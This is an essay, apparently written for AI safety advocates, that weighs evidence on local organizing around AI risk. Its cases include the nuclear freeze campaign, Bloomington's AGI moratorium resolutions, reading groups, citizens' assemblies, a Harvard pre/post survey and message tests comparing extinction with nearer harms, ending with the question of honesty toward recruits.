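On June 12 of that year, a crowd marched to Central Park in New York. Lovely gives an estimate of 1 million people, while a caption in Solomon's *Time for a Transnational Uprising Against a Reckless Escalation* (2023) gives 750,000. Either number would have made it one of the largest demonstrations in American history up to then.

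The historian Henry Maar, whose book on the freeze Lovely draws on, concludes that religious groups were the movement's most important backers and calls the Catholic bishops its "moral backbone." In 1983 the bishops published a pastoral letter that supported agreements to halt the testing, production and deployment of new nuclear weapons. Catholics who would not have gone to a peace group's meeting could discuss the arms race in their own parish. Labor unions, retired admirals and Hollywood celebrities also supported the movement, and it deliberately sought out Republicans.

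The two governments never adopted a freeze. The House of Representatives passed a nonbinding resolution for one in May 1983, but the Senate rejected it, and within weeks the House voted to fund the new MX missile. Reagan won 49 states in 1984. Yet in 1987 he and the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, signed a treaty to eliminate a whole class of nuclear missiles.

Historians disagree about how much the movement contributed to that. Lawrence Wittner, who wrote a history of the campaigns against nuclear weapons, argues that public pressure pushed Reagan to soften his language and negotiate. Paul Lettow stresses that Reagan himself had long wanted to abolish nuclear weapons. Beth Fischer places the turning point in late 1983 and early 1984, when Reagan became afraid of an accidental war. Other historians give most of the credit to Gorbachev.

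Reagan began to talk more about peace before Gorbachev took power in March 1985, so Gorbachev can't have caused that change. But it came after the great march and around the time of Reagan's own fright, and we can't separate their effects by the dates alone. The treaty also needed a Soviet leader willing to sign it. The movement didn't get the freeze it asked for, but it probably made negotiation more attractive to a president who had several other reasons to want it.

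AI safety advocates have copied parts of the nuclear freeze campaign. A pause on frontier AI is about as easy to explain as a freeze, and PauseAI also wants it to be international. But people in 1980 already knew what a nuclear bomb could do, because two had destroyed cities. The American government also owned its weapons, and Congress could have stopped building them by refusing the yearly funding, whereas private companies pay for most frontier AI. Seven years passed between Forsberg's call for a freeze and the 1987 treaty, which is longer than many AI safety advocates think they have.

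### Local resolutions on AI

A town that wants to follow the freeze campaign's example can pass a resolution about AI itself. The resolution would not directly affect any company, but it would address the danger that AI safety advocates care about. The clearest of the few examples is from Bloomington, Indiana, a university city whose council tried twice.

In 2023 Dave Rollo, a member of the Common Council in Bloomington, Indiana, proposed a *Resolution on the Hazards of Artificial Intelligence*. It called for a moratorium on artificial general intelligence (AGI) until the technology was guaranteed to be aligned with human values and well-being. The resolution also asked officials at every level of government to learn about AI's existential risks. If it had passed, the city clerk would have sent copies to state leaders, Indiana's members of Congress and the president.

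B Square Bulletin's *Bloomington resolution on hazards of general AI withdrawn* reports that about six hours before the meeting, council members heard that Indiana University was worried that the resolution could affect its funding for technology research. The head of the local economic development corporation said that the city should lead by working with the university's researchers rather than just call for a moratorium. A council member doubted that the state would listen when its flagship university was opposed. Nobody called the concerns about AI silly, but few members were enthusiastic, and Rollo withdrew the resolution when it was clear that he would probably lose.

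He tried again in June 2026, and the council passed the new version 9–0. The Bloomington Common Council's *On the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) urges federal representatives to impose a moratorium on AGI development unless it is guaranteed not to pose an extinction risk, and to seek international agreements so that the rules apply everywhere. It also calls on other local governments to help raise awareness of the danger.

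Several things had changed in three years. The new resolution could cite tests in which AI models had deceived people, and a news report that Anthropic had called for a global pause days before the vote. The council also had a new president, Isak Asare, who had been a candidate for the council in 2023 and helped run a program on cybersecurity and global policy at the university. This time Rollo contacted the university's computing school, according to Indiana Public Media's *Council adopts resolution opposing AGI research without safeguards* (2026). Any of these changes could explain the result, but one council's record isn't enough to tell which did.

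The vote is also weak evidence of grassroots organizing. Only a few citizens spoke, and one of them talked about AI's effect on democracy. A committed council member seems to have done most of the work, much as a sympathetic staff member helped the Pittsburgh coalition. Bloomington is only one city, whereas the freeze campaign won over hundreds of councils.

City officials may find it more natural to regulate their own use of AI. At Bloomington's 2023 meeting, a resident suggested that the city promise never to use hiring or financial algorithms trained on discriminatory data. In *The Berkeley Rule*, Bartlett and Tregub (2026) asked their fellow council members in Berkeley, California, to endorse ten principles for the city's AI systems. A council can carry out a policy like that itself, so its members have a practical reason to discuss it. An advocate who helps write one would get to know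 the council members before asking them for a resolution on extinction.

A group that wants to repeat Bloomington's success could start with the people who stopped the first attempt. It could visit the local university and the business association months before the vote, ask what they are afraid of losing, and explain that the resolution is about AGI, not medical or climate research. It could then bring 30 residents to the meeting, including a few who came to the last one about a data center, because the member of Congress who receives a copy of the resolution will want to know whether anyone besides the sponsor cared about it.

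## Discussion groups and public talks

In a discussion group, people can ask why engineers couldn't just switch off a dangerous AI system, hear the answer, and say that it isn't convincing. Anyone who still has doubts can think it over and come back the next week. Public hearings and rallies are less suited to this kind of exchange, because residents can speak only briefly at a hearing and most people at a rally can't speak at all.

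One online group meets every Thursday evening, European time, to discuss an article about AI safety. The host summarizes it for about half an hour, the members discuss it, and they choose the next week's reading. *AISafety.com Reading Group session 328* announced a discussion of one chapter of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book arguing that superintelligent AI would kill everyone. Two members who disagreed about the book planned to present it together, after working hard to understand each other.

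### Courses, books and deliberations

An organizer can run a course with a set syllabus, a discussion of a book or film, or a balanced deliberation. In a deliberation, people with different views learn about a subject from several sides and then agree on recommendations.

| | Course | Book or film discussion | Balanced deliberation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the material | The course's organizers | The host, who picks the title | The organizers, often with outside experts checking it for balance |
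| Who leads | A facilitator who knows the subject | A volunteer, sometimes from a campaign | A facilitator with no stake in the result |
| What happens afterward | Help with finding work or money for projects | An invitation to join a campaign, or nothing | A report to officials or companies |

BlueDot Impact is a nonprofit that trains people to work on AI safety. One of its courses, *Technical AI Safety*, takes about 30 hours, over six days or six weeks. For each session, participants read and write for two or three hours and then join about eight others on a two-hour video call led by an AI safety expert. BlueDot looks for promising people during the course, introduces them to employers and offers some of them grants.

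It has also published attendance figures, which few discussion groups do. Jones (2024) reported in *AI Alignment June 2024 course retrospective* that 67 percent of participants attended the eighth session and half completed a project. Among people who took a 2022 forerunner of that course, the number working roughly full-time on AI safety later rose from 18 to 123. The organizers estimated that only about 20 of the 123 would not have been doing so without the course. That is still a good result for a course meant to produce researchers, but a nurse who wants to keep her job and talk to her colleagues about AI needs a different kind of help afterward.

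Book discussions require less of participants. Trajectory Labs, an AI safety group in Toronto, held a reading group on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* on Monday evenings from October 2025. It supplied the book and required no experience, and its event page lists 30 people as having attended. PauseAI SF also drew 30 people to a discussion in San Francisco, and PauseAI Scotland drew 13 to one at an Edinburgh bookshop. These counts may include people who signed up but didn't attend. They also don't show how many people returned or took any action afterward, which an organizer would most want to know.

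A film can draw a larger audience in one evening. *The AI Doc*, which opened in American theaters in March 2026, follows a filmmaker about to become a father as he tries to understand AI's dangers and promises. In *“The AI Doc” Opens Friday*, the nonprofit Center for Humane Technology offered viewers a discussion guide and asked them to join its online campaign. But hosts can't decide what people will talk about. Dartmouth's *AI’s Future Depends on Today’s Choices* (2026) describes a panel after a campus screening in May that moved from superintelligence and extinction to how society uses AI and who benefits. That might have frustrated an advocate, but it may have been what the audience wanted to discuss.

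The clearest example of local deliberation is in Snohomish County, north of Seattle, where residents spent three weekends in spring 2026 on how the county government should use AI. KNKX's *Snohomish County looks to its residents for AI policy* (2026) reports that organizers mailed invitations to thousands of residents and chose a demographically representative group from those who replied. Each member got $500, and the organizers provided childcare. KNKX counted 29 members, while the National Civic League's *Snohomish County Civic Assembly on AI* gives 40 for the first weekend. If both are right, more than a quarter of the members dropped out despite the pay.

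Members questioned experts, acted out scenes such as a 911 call answered by an obtuse AI system, and voted anonymously on their phones. A recommendation needed 80 percent support to pass. Thirty-five of more than 50 passed, according to New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI*, including a rule that humans always make final decisions and a board to oversee the county's AI systems. A proposal that AI should assist county employees rather than replace whole departments failed with 79 percent support.

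Some members changed their minds in opposite directions. A software engineer who used AI every day began to give more weight to its social effects, and a woman who had hoped to "basically just stop everything" came to see its value for translation. Another member, Jessica Rhodes, complained that facilitators kept steering the group away from data centers and the environment. She and a few others used their own time to write recommendations, which the organizers eventually agreed to print as an appendix. A member who wanted to discuss human extinction would probably have met the same resistance, because the county had asked only about its own use of AI.

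### The Harvard study

On March 11, 2026, about 180 people came to a book talk at Harvard by Nate Soares, president of the AI safety nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Soares wrote the book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, with Eliezer Yudkowsky. He spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes, partly with objections Kestin had gathered beforehand. One was that AI models trained on human writing might be better able to understand human values than earlier kinds of AI. The audience then asked questions for another 13 minutes.

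*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports anonymous surveys taken just before and just after the event. Kestin and Soares received 129 responses to the first survey and 113 to the second, and could match 89 people who took both. The main question was how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power if companies kept developing it largely unimpeded. Another was whether reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

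| 89 people who took both surveys | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Median estimate of the risk | 50% | 70% |
| Mean estimate of the risk | 50.5% | 56.9% |
| Agreed that it should be a global priority | 93% | 96% |
| Agreed strongly | 73% | 85% |
| Mean confidence in their estimate (1 to 5) | 2.72 | 3.02 |

The jump in the median makes the change look larger than it was. People chose among seven ranges, such as 40 to 60 percent, and Kestin and Soares counted each answer as the midpoint of its range, so the median rose 20 points when the middle answer moved up one range. The mean rose by about 6 points. Of the 89 people, 54 chose the same range both times, 29 moved up and 6 moved down. The rise from 93 to 96 percent on the priority question amounts to two more people, although 11 more agreed strongly.

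People who had known less about the subject were more likely to raise their estimates. Of the 15 who had previously heard only a little about it, 60 percent gave a higher estimate afterward and none gave a lower one. Among people with moderate knowledge, 39 percent moved up, as did 22 percent of those who had heard a great deal. None of the ten self-described experts moved up, and two moved down. Kestin and Soares suggest that experts may have been better able to engage with the counterarguments, but the group was small, and they call the finding tentative. They also asked about earlier knowledge only in the second survey, so people shaken by the talk may have concluded that they had known very little before.

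Newcomers' confidence also rose the most, by 0.8 points on the five-point scale. Kestin and Soares take the link between higher estimates and higher confidence as a sign that people had really updated their beliefs. But a persuasive speaker with a weak case could also make newcomers more confident, so rising confidence isn't evidence that they had learned to judge the argument well.

These 89 people were unusual even before Soares spoke, because they had chosen to attend an evening about a book with an alarming title and only one of them had heard nothing about the subject. AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023 gave a median of 5 percent, a tenth of this audience's figure before the talk, though that survey did not ask them to assume that companies would be largely unimpeded. About half the people in the room are missing from the matched results. Forty of them took the first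 survey but not the second, and if many of those were skeptics who left early, the average would be misleading.

Without a control group, it is hard to say what caused the shift. The event probably did, since the news can't have changed much in about an hour, but some people may have raised their answers because they could tell what the speaker hoped for. The study also can't separate the effects of the talk and the discussion, so it gives organizers no reason to add a long conversation rather than show a 13-minute video. Because the second survey came immediately afterward, nobody knows whether the newcomers still gave higher estimates a month later, or whether any of them wrote to a legislator. Soares gave the talk and co-wrote both the book and the study, which is another reason for someone else to repeat the study.

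A bookshop could run a better test cheaply. If 180 people signed up, it could invite a random half this month and the other half in three months. Both halves would answer the survey just before the second event, so the difference between their answers would show how much of the first event's effect had lasted. Researchers have done longer follow-ups on other subjects. *The Challenge of Scaling Deliberation*, by James Fishkin (who developed deliberative polling) and others, examined how people had voted a year after a large deliberation.

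### When organizers choose people at random

In November 2025 the Swiss university EPFL brought 40 people together for four days to discuss AI. The EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that the organizers wrote to 7,000 randomly chosen addresses in French-speaking Switzerland. Of the 734 people who answered a questionnaire, 177 were willing to attend. They then drew 40 of the 177 by lot, adjusting the odds so that the group would resemble the population in age, sex, education and politics.

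The participants heard from experts and two politicians, chose five issues, and wrote 20 proposals. They asked for a federal AI office, taxes on providers whose AI causes lasting job losses, labels for human-made work, and a task force against cybercrime. In their opening statement, they called for limits on AI systems' power to make decisions by themselves. They did not propose a pause, even though 63 percent of people who answered the questionnaire had been very or extremely worried about AI becoming too powerful or uncontrollable.

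On average, participants reported a more favorable view of AI at the end. The assembly had no control group either, and its exit survey also took place immediately afterward. But it is a useful contrast with Harvard, because in both cases people moved toward the view one might expect of their host. EPFL develops AI, a professor from its AI center gave the main introductory lecture, and one proposal was for lasting public funding of AI research at places such as EPFL. The participants nevertheless rated EPFL's neutrality at 9.8 out of 11. People may not notice a slant, or there may have been little slant to notice and the participants just learned about uses of AI that they liked.

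Studies with control groups make it less likely that the Swiss result was a fluke. In deliberative polling, as *DeliberationBench* (2026) explains, organizers survey a random sample, give it balanced materials, let small groups question competing experts, and survey everyone again. In 2023 Stanford and Meta ran this process with 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States, and a control group of 1,108 took only the surveys. Stanford CDDRL's *Navigating the Future of AI* reports that positive views of AI rose, notably among people unfamiliar with it. Newcomers at Harvard, however, became more worried. The two events used different questions, but together their results suggest that newcomers' views depend heavily on what they hear first.

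Later deliberations have mostly been about more immediate subjects than extinction. In October 2025, 202 Americans and another 52 people from Colorado discussed rules for algorithms that help make decisions about jobs, housing and health care, according to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*. The next month, 503 people in the United States and India discussed AI agents in a forum whose partners included Meta and Microsoft. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* reports that participants preferred agents for low-risk tasks but were open to medical and financial uses with safeguards. Landemore (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, proposes an assembly on a question much closer to AI safety advocates' concerns, though it might not choose the pause that some of them want.

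### Reaching people who aren't already interested

Many events attract people who are already familiar with the subject. LISA's *Screening 'The AI Doc'* advertised "the documentary everyone in AI Safety has been talking about," and 25 people signed up. Skeptics have their own groups, such as the AI Skeptics Reading Group, whose newsletter has passed 100 issues. The two sides can therefore discuss AI for years without meeting each other.

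Random invitations are expensive and only partly solve the problem. Only about 2.5 percent of the people EPFL wrote to were willing to attend, and they were more likely to have a degree and less likely to be on the political right than questionnaire respondents as a whole. The organizers could partly correct this in the final draw because they had 177 people to choose from. A volunteer holding a discussion in a library room will not have that many.

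An organizer could offer to help a group that already meets. The Seattle Intellectual Book Club chose *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* as its 41st book and let people come without finishing it. In November 2026 a group of secular humanists scheduled an evening called *Is AI going to kill us all?* (2026) in a South Carolina public library. Local hosts can reach people a national organization would miss. In *Making good* (O'Keeffe, Kambo and colleagues, 2025), researchers from Belfast, Brixton and Southampton provided the places and relationships that brought 47 people into discussions of AI and the public good.

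An advocate who helps such a group has to accept that it may not agree with her. I'd Rather Be Writing's *AI Book Club* describes another club's discussion of the book, in which several members found the authors' certainty off-putting and thought the arguments were untestable. The discussion may have won few supporters, but an advocate there would have learned which objections to prepare for.

### One-sided materials and group pressure

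A campaign group doesn't have to be neutral, because people who go to a PauseAI book night can see who is hosting it. But newcomers to a course or library series presented as an introduction will assume that they have heard the main objections. Such a series could pair a chapter by Yudkowsky and Soares with a reading from *What To Read To Stay Grounded Amidst AI Doomerism* (Bender, Hanna and Muldowney, 2026), which argues that people who fear AI and people who promote it share a mistaken belief that powerful, autonomous AI is inevitable. That list is one-sided too, so it would be a poor syllabus by itself.

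Good materials won't help much if people are afraid to disagree. Someone who thinks the risk is tiny may keep quiet after six neighbors have called it terrifying, and the six may then become more certain because nobody objected. Psychologists have often found that like-minded people take more extreme positions after talking together. *DeliberationBench* notes that deliberative polls have sometimes had the opposite effect on politically divided policy questions. This is probably because their groups are mixed and their materials are balanced.

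A volunteer can use some of the methods without the budget. She can ask everyone to write down an estimate and one doubt before anyone speaks, collect the unsigned papers, and read out the doubts first. A participant's *Reflections on Lens Academy AI Risk Fundamentals* describes a course that asks people to write down everything they remember from a reading before looking at it again. The same exercise at the start of a meeting would give a shy member something to say. If two members disagree strongly, she could ask them to present the next chapter together.

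### From talking to acting

Groups that discuss AI often stop meeting when they finish the book, and the usual next steps don't produce local organizers. BlueDot steers people toward jobs, and the film's campaign sends them to a website. An advocate could end the last meeting with a petition for a pause, but if she had promised a balanced discussion, members might reasonably feel tricked. It would be more honest to ask them what, if anything, they want to do next, and to invite those who want a pause to a separate meeting.

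Some members may prefer to bring more people into the discussion. The Citizens' Track on AI, an international campaign, invites people to organize community assemblies, and in September 2026 it was working on a toolkit for them. Organizing an assembly would suit members who agree that the public should have a say but disagree about what it should decide.

At BlueDot's 2024 rates, a group that began with twelve people would have eight at the eighth session, and six would complete a project. A library group would probably do worse, since BlueDot's participants had applied for their places and many wanted careers in the field. But even three completed projects could be useful if each one involved leading a discussion somewhere the member already belongs. A bus driver could prepare a discussion for his union branch with the facilitator's help, then review how it went with her the next day, while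 he still remembers which questions he couldn't answer.

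## Whether to begin with extinction or with nearer harms

A bus driver giving a talk on AI to his union branch could open with the risk that AI kills everyone, if that is why he got involved, or with something his coworkers already worry about, such as driverless buses. Advocates disagree about which opening brings in more people and whether those people will go on to support limits on frontier AI.

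### What voters support and what they vote on

Americans are much more likely to want AI regulated than to base their vote on it. In September 2026 Quinnipiac University found that 86 percent of adults supported independent safety standards for AI even if the standards slowed development. In October AP-NORC, a polling partnership that includes the Associated Press, asked 1,119 adults which issues were among the most important in their vote. EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) reports both polls.

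| Issue | Adults who named it among the most important in their vote |
|---|---|
| The economy | 85% |
| Cost of living | 84% |
| Health care | 69% |
| The Iran war | 64% |
| Artificial intelligence | 35% |

Even if everyone in that 35 percent supported the safety standards, about half of American adults would support them without counting AI among their most important issues. The 35 percent is also generous, because people could name several issues. It includes voters who fear for their jobs or electricity bills as well as any who fear extinction.

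Gallup asked registered voters a stricter question that month, and 30 percent called data center construction extremely important to their vote for Congress, compared with 47 percent for the situation in Iran. The economy, health care and the Iran war led the list, according to Saad's *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (2026). Concern about AI's effect on the environment has been growing, however, according to another AP-NORC poll reported in PBS News' *The one issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* (2026).

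The gap between opinion and salience exists in Europe too. In a June 2025 survey of the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland, people ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. The gap may be narrowing in Britain, where *UK Compass* finds that the public overwhelmingly wants more active regulation and that views on AI increasingly influence how people vote.

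Wiblin thinks the American government could stop a race to superintelligence if AI risk were the country's top priority, or perhaps its second or third. An organizer therefore needs an opening that makes people care enough to act, because she gains little by persuading one more person that AI needs rules. Researchers have begun to test which openings motivate people to act.

### A British trial of different harms

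In March 2026 Social Change Lab, the group that studies protest movements, ran a trial with 3,467 British adults. It assigned them at random to read about different harms from AI and then measured their willingness to act. The lab registered its plans in advance, which makes it harder to pick out flattering results afterwards. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, an essay by a technology founder new to AI safety, gives these scores from the trial:

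| Harm | Score |
|---|---|
| Environmental harm | 100 |
| Job loss | 58 |
| Harm to relationships | 38 |
| Human extinction | 14 |

The scores are not percentages of people. Environmental harm got exactly 100, which suggests that the lab set the strongest harm to 100 and scored the others against it. The essay doesn't explain what a score of zero would mean, but zero can't be the score of the weakest harm, because that was extinction, which got 14.

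Whether an organizer should start with extinction depends heavily on what a score of zero means. Suppose 30 percent of people who read about environmental harm were willing to act. If zero means that nobody was willing, extinction's score of 14 corresponds to about 4 percent, and starting with it would be foolish. But if zero stands for people who read about no harm at all, and 25 percent of them were willing to act anyway, extinction's score corresponds to 25.7 percent. Starting with extinction would then persuade only about four fewer people in every hundred than starting with environmental harm. These percentages are invented, but both versions fit the published scores.

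Chance may also have affected the order. In its funding proposal on the site Manifund, the lab planned to divide participants into eight groups. If it kept that design, each group had about 430 people, and a difference of less than six percentage points between two groups could easily be luck. The lab also proposed a good measure of action, which was whether people would sign a petition or join a campaign group. More than a quarter of participants in the trial signed a real petition for AI regulation, but that total includes everyone, whatever they had read, so it doesn't show that reading about environmental harm led to more signatures than reading about extinction.

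Anger was the only emotion that predicted action. People were also more likely to act if they thought the harm had already started, and if they were concerned for others, especially those they felt responsible for. These links don't prove that making people angrier would make them act, because people already inclined to act may also be quicker to get angry.

The essay compares PauseAI's largest protest so far, which drew about 300 people in London in February 2026, with a petition against a data center in one small Pennsylvania town, which got more than 1,800 signatures. But signing a petition takes much less effort than marching, and the people in that town were opposing a specific building.

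### An American test of messages

Extinction also came last in an American study, *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025). Two of the researchers work for the Seismic Foundation, which studies public opinion on AI and looks for groups likely to take action. In October 2025 they tested 18 short messages on 1,063 Americans, with three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each person answered 15 questions, each time picking the most and the least compelling of four randomly chosen messages.

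Jobs and children were the best-performing themes. Existential risk was the worst or second-worst for most groups, though it ranked fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24. Messages about weapons of mass destruction appealed mainly to Trump voters and the oldest respondents.

Making people choose between messages stops them from calling everything compelling, but it only ranks the messages. A theme that would move many people to act still comes last if the other five would move more. The respondents also judged which messages would get them to act, and nobody checked whether they did.

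Three messages is also a small sample for a whole theme. One mental health message, in which AI was a good therapist until it made the speaker doubt reality, did badly enough to lower the theme's average. People chose the other two as best about as often as worst. Better wording might also have helped the extinction messages, although Trippenbach and colleagues found that theme generally mattered more than style.

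Extinction is a weak opening according to both the American and British studies, but they don't settle which nearer harm to use instead. Environmental harm did best in Britain but was not one of the American themes. The British trial did not test harm to children. Jobs did best in the American study, yet people in its focus groups rarely saw politics as the answer to losing a job and thought it was up to them to retrain. A union branch may be the best place to talk about jobs because its members are used to dealing with job losses together.

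### Three psychological barriers

Trippenbach and colleagues give three reasons why people don't respond well to warnings of extinction. One is that people avoid thinking about their own death. According to psychological research known as terror management theory, people reminded of death defend their self-esteem and existing beliefs. They may therefore dismiss a message such as "if anyone builds it, everyone dies" soon after it gets their attention.

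People also underestimate exponential growth. Suppose an AI system's ability, on some scale, doubles every four months. Someone who saw it go from 1 to 2 in the first four months might expect it to keep gaining one point every four months and reach 7 after two years, but it would reach 64. An advocate who says AI could become uncontrollable within a few years may sound absurd to anyone who expects steady growth.

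The remaining barrier is the self-reference effect. People remember and engage with information better when they can connect it to their own lives. Nobody has lived through an AI takeover, but a parent can easily imagine a child becoming too attached to a chatbot. Searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until August 2025, when news spread about suicides linked to chatbots.

The evidence for these barriers comes mostly from research on other subjects. It is weakest for the fear of death, since about twenty laboratories that repeated a classic terror management experiment found little sign of the effect. Nuclear war is also a problem for the theory, because it reminds people of death as much as any subject could, yet the freeze campaign still filled Central Park. Trippenbach and colleagues reply that people in 1983 had seen pictures of Hiroshima, and many remembered the Second World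 War. That explains why the self-reference effect didn't hold the campaign back, but not why the fear of death didn't.

*Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* suggests another barrier, which is that a story in which everyone dies has no survivor to root for and gives the listener nothing to do. An organizer can at least give the listener something to do by ending with a specific request.

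### Whether fear of losing control has fallen

The essay also attributes to the Seismic Foundation a finding that public concern about losing control of AI fell from 67 to 36 percent in two years, while warnings of extinction were becoming more common. If that were true, the warnings might be reducing concern.

Advocates shouldn't repeat the claim that concern fell by 31 points in two years. Trippenbach and colleagues, who include Seismic staff, write that about 60 percent of people are concerned about losing control and that the figure is "holding steady." They cite the same 2025 Seismic survey of more than 10,000 people, along with a British government survey from 2023. Seismic surveyed people only once, in June 2025, so a two-year fall must depend on an earlier survey. Two surveys can easily differ by 31 points if they cover different countries, or if one measures any concern and the other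 only strong concern. Seismic's own announcement, *On the Razor's Edge*, describes concern about AI as close to breaking into the mainstream.

Later polling doesn't suggest that concern has collapsed either. In June, GZERO Media (2026) reported on an international poll in which loss of human control, job loss and misuse were among the most common fears about AI. Many respondents described scenarios in which AI "takes control."

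### Talk of extinction and concern about present harms

Some critics of AI safety groups argue that talk of extinction distracts people from harms AI is already causing. The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this in experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read headlines about AI as a catastrophic risk. As *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* notes, those participants became more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about immediate harms.

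A union member who hears about extinction is therefore unlikely to stop caring about surveillance at work. But reading a few headlines is very different from giving up an evening for a meeting. If a branch holds only one meeting on AI and spends it on superintelligence, it has no time left to discuss surveillance, however much its members care about both.

### Making a distant danger feel close

Extinction may do badly as an opening topic partly because of how advocates describe it. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* compared stories about harm from AI, most of them from real news reports. The most compelling was an invented story about one identifiable victim of a nerve agent designed by AI. A large future danger can evidently hold people's attention if they can picture what it does to somebody.

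Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *The As-If Machine*, went further and put participants into the story. Participants described their own circumstances, and an AI system wrote the beginning of a story about their lives. They then spent about six minutes continuing it with the system's suggestions. In one experiment, with 1,007 people, the story was about waiting 14 months to see a medical specialist after cuts to science funding. In the other, with 894 people, it was about a cyberattack on satellites. Some participants instead read an expert's story on the same subject, and others used the system to write about something unrelated.

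In both experiments, writing about their own lives made participants feel closer to the risk. The average writer felt closer to it than nearly two thirds of the people who read the expert's story. Views on policy changed much less consistently. Support for protecting satellites rose clearly, by about half a standard deviation compared with people who read the expert's story. Support for science funding rose by less than a third as much and was not clearly higher than among people who had written about something unrelated.

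Neither experiment was about AI risk, but few people have experienced a satellite attack, so the results suggest that advocates can get past the self-reference barrier. They also show that someone can feel close to a danger without changing her mind about what the government should do. Having a chatbot write the story would be awkward for an AI safety group, but an organizer could try the method with pen and paper by asking people to describe an ordinary workday after the computer systems they depend on stop following instructions.

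### The case for starting with nearer harms

The people who most need to hear about frontier AI often don't yet have a reason to listen. A parent worried about her son's chatbot will stay for a conversation about it, and she may then learn that its makers can't fully predict or control what it does. That fact is also central to the argument about more powerful systems. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* predicts that an engaged public will be "a teachable one."

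Narrow campaigns have sometimes produced broad laws. After the death of Molly Russell, a British teenager, her father campaigned against the harmful material that Instagram showed her. A coroner found that online content had contributed to her death, and attention shifted from what she had viewed to how companies design their platforms. Britain's Online Safety Act now covers many other harms, and ministers keep adding to it. The essay argues that the law has survived strong opposition because voters in every party care about child safety. It expresses the hope that campaigns over chatbots or jobs could lead to independent testing, incident reporting and outside oversight, all of which would also help control frontier AI.

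Starting with nearer harms also lets organizers work with people who will never accept the extinction argument. Some people worry about the damage AI is already doing but think talk of extinction is wrong and helps AI companies advertise how powerful their products are. They would refuse to join a movement only about extinction, but they might support the same law on testing.

The argument's weak point is how much the laws overlap, which the essay acknowledges is its least proven claim. The Online Safety Act expanded from some online harms to others, but it never had to stop a company from building something. A law requiring chatbots to check users' ages could pass with huge support without affecting the training of frontier AI.

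### The case for stating the main danger first

People who join because of a nearer harm may be satisfied once somebody fixes it. An AI company can add parental controls, pay for retraining or promise to keep a nurse in charge of decisions, and then go on building more powerful systems. If the advocates had said from the start that they wanted a pause on frontier AI, people would be less likely to mistake these concessions for success. A broad message can also draw the group away from its original goal, since new members may reasonably want it to work on the problem it recruited them for.

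Speaking plainly also changes what other people feel able to say. Many people who are worried about AI keep quiet. Wiblin urges them to tell their friends, family and colleagues candidly, because people judge which views are reasonable partly by what those they trust say. If every advocate in a town talks only about water and jobs, a resident who privately fears losing control of AI will think she is the only one. If an AI accident later makes that fear seem realistic, people whose coworkers had warned them will be readier to act.

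Arguments about extinction have persuaded some audiences. ControlAI persuaded more than 100 British parliamentarians from several parties to publicly support AI safety measures by warning of catastrophic risk, and newcomers at the Harvard book talk became more worried. But ControlAI briefed those politicians as part of its inside strategy, and the Harvard audience chose to come, so neither case shows that the argument works on people who stop only out of politeness.

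An advocate can also state the main danger without starting with death. She can say, "The companies are trying to build something they may not be able to control." That expresses what worries her, and the polls suggest that many people already share that fear. The message tests don't show how well this opening would work, because they compared extinction or existential risk with nearer harms.

The choice between the two strategies depends on how many people recruited through a nearer harm come to support limits on frontier AI, which nobody has measured. Suppose 100 conversations that start with extinction bring six people to a meeting, and four of them come to support a pause. If 100 conversations that start with jobs bring 18 people, starting with jobs works better only if at least five of them come to support a pause. The message tests are about attendance. The closest evidence on whether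 recruits then come to support limits is discouraging, because growing opposition to data centers in 2026 didn't raise the already high share of Americans who wanted more regulation of AI.

### Whether starting with a nearer harm is honest

A parent who joins a campaign about chatbots and learns three months later that its organizers mainly wanted to prevent human extinction may feel that they used her son to recruit her. She might not have minded the extinction argument if they had told her at the start, but they let her give up her evenings for a purpose they had kept from her.

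An advocate can reply that every conversation has to start somewhere, and that nobody accuses a teacher of hiding the rest of the course when she starts with what the class already knows. This is a good defense if the advocate cares about children's safety and mentions her larger worry soon afterwards, but not if she has no interest in chatbots and talks about them only because a study found that the subject works. In that case she would do better to mention them so briefly that nobody could think they were her reason for coming, or to let a member who does care about them give the talk.

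The order of topics is a teaching choice that advocates can make freely. Honesty depends more on what listeners know when they agree to something, so an organizer can tell people the group's main aim before asking for a signature, a phone number or an evening of their time. Some people will leave when they hear it, but they would have had reason to feel tricked if they had found out later.

The rule is also prudent because advocates discuss their messaging on public forums, where anyone can read an essay advising against leading with extinction. A company that opposes a child safety bill could show legislators the essay and accuse the parents who support the bill of fronting for somebody else. The accusation would do little damage if the parents already knew about the group's larger aim and could explain why they still wanted the bill.

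Advocates who start with extinction have to be honest too. Experts disagree widely about how likely it is, and someone who says that AI "will" kill everyone when he thinks the chance is one in ten is misleading his listener.

### Two conversations with a nurse

Imagine a nurse whose hospital uses software to estimate which patients are likely to get worse. A volunteer who wants to start with a nearer harm asks her whether AI has changed anything on her ward. She says that last month the software rated a patient as low risk when she thought he looked ill, and that she had to make two phone calls to overrule it. The volunteer asks who tested the software and whether the nurses can switch it off. She is annoyed that she doesn't know.

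The volunteer then tells her that the ward's software is much simpler than the systems that worry him most. He fears that companies are building AI that nobody will be able to switch off, and that it could kill everyone. His group wants governments to pause that work. He invites her to a meeting on Thursday only after telling her this. If she is interested only in the ward's software, he can give her the name of someone in the nurses' union who works on it.

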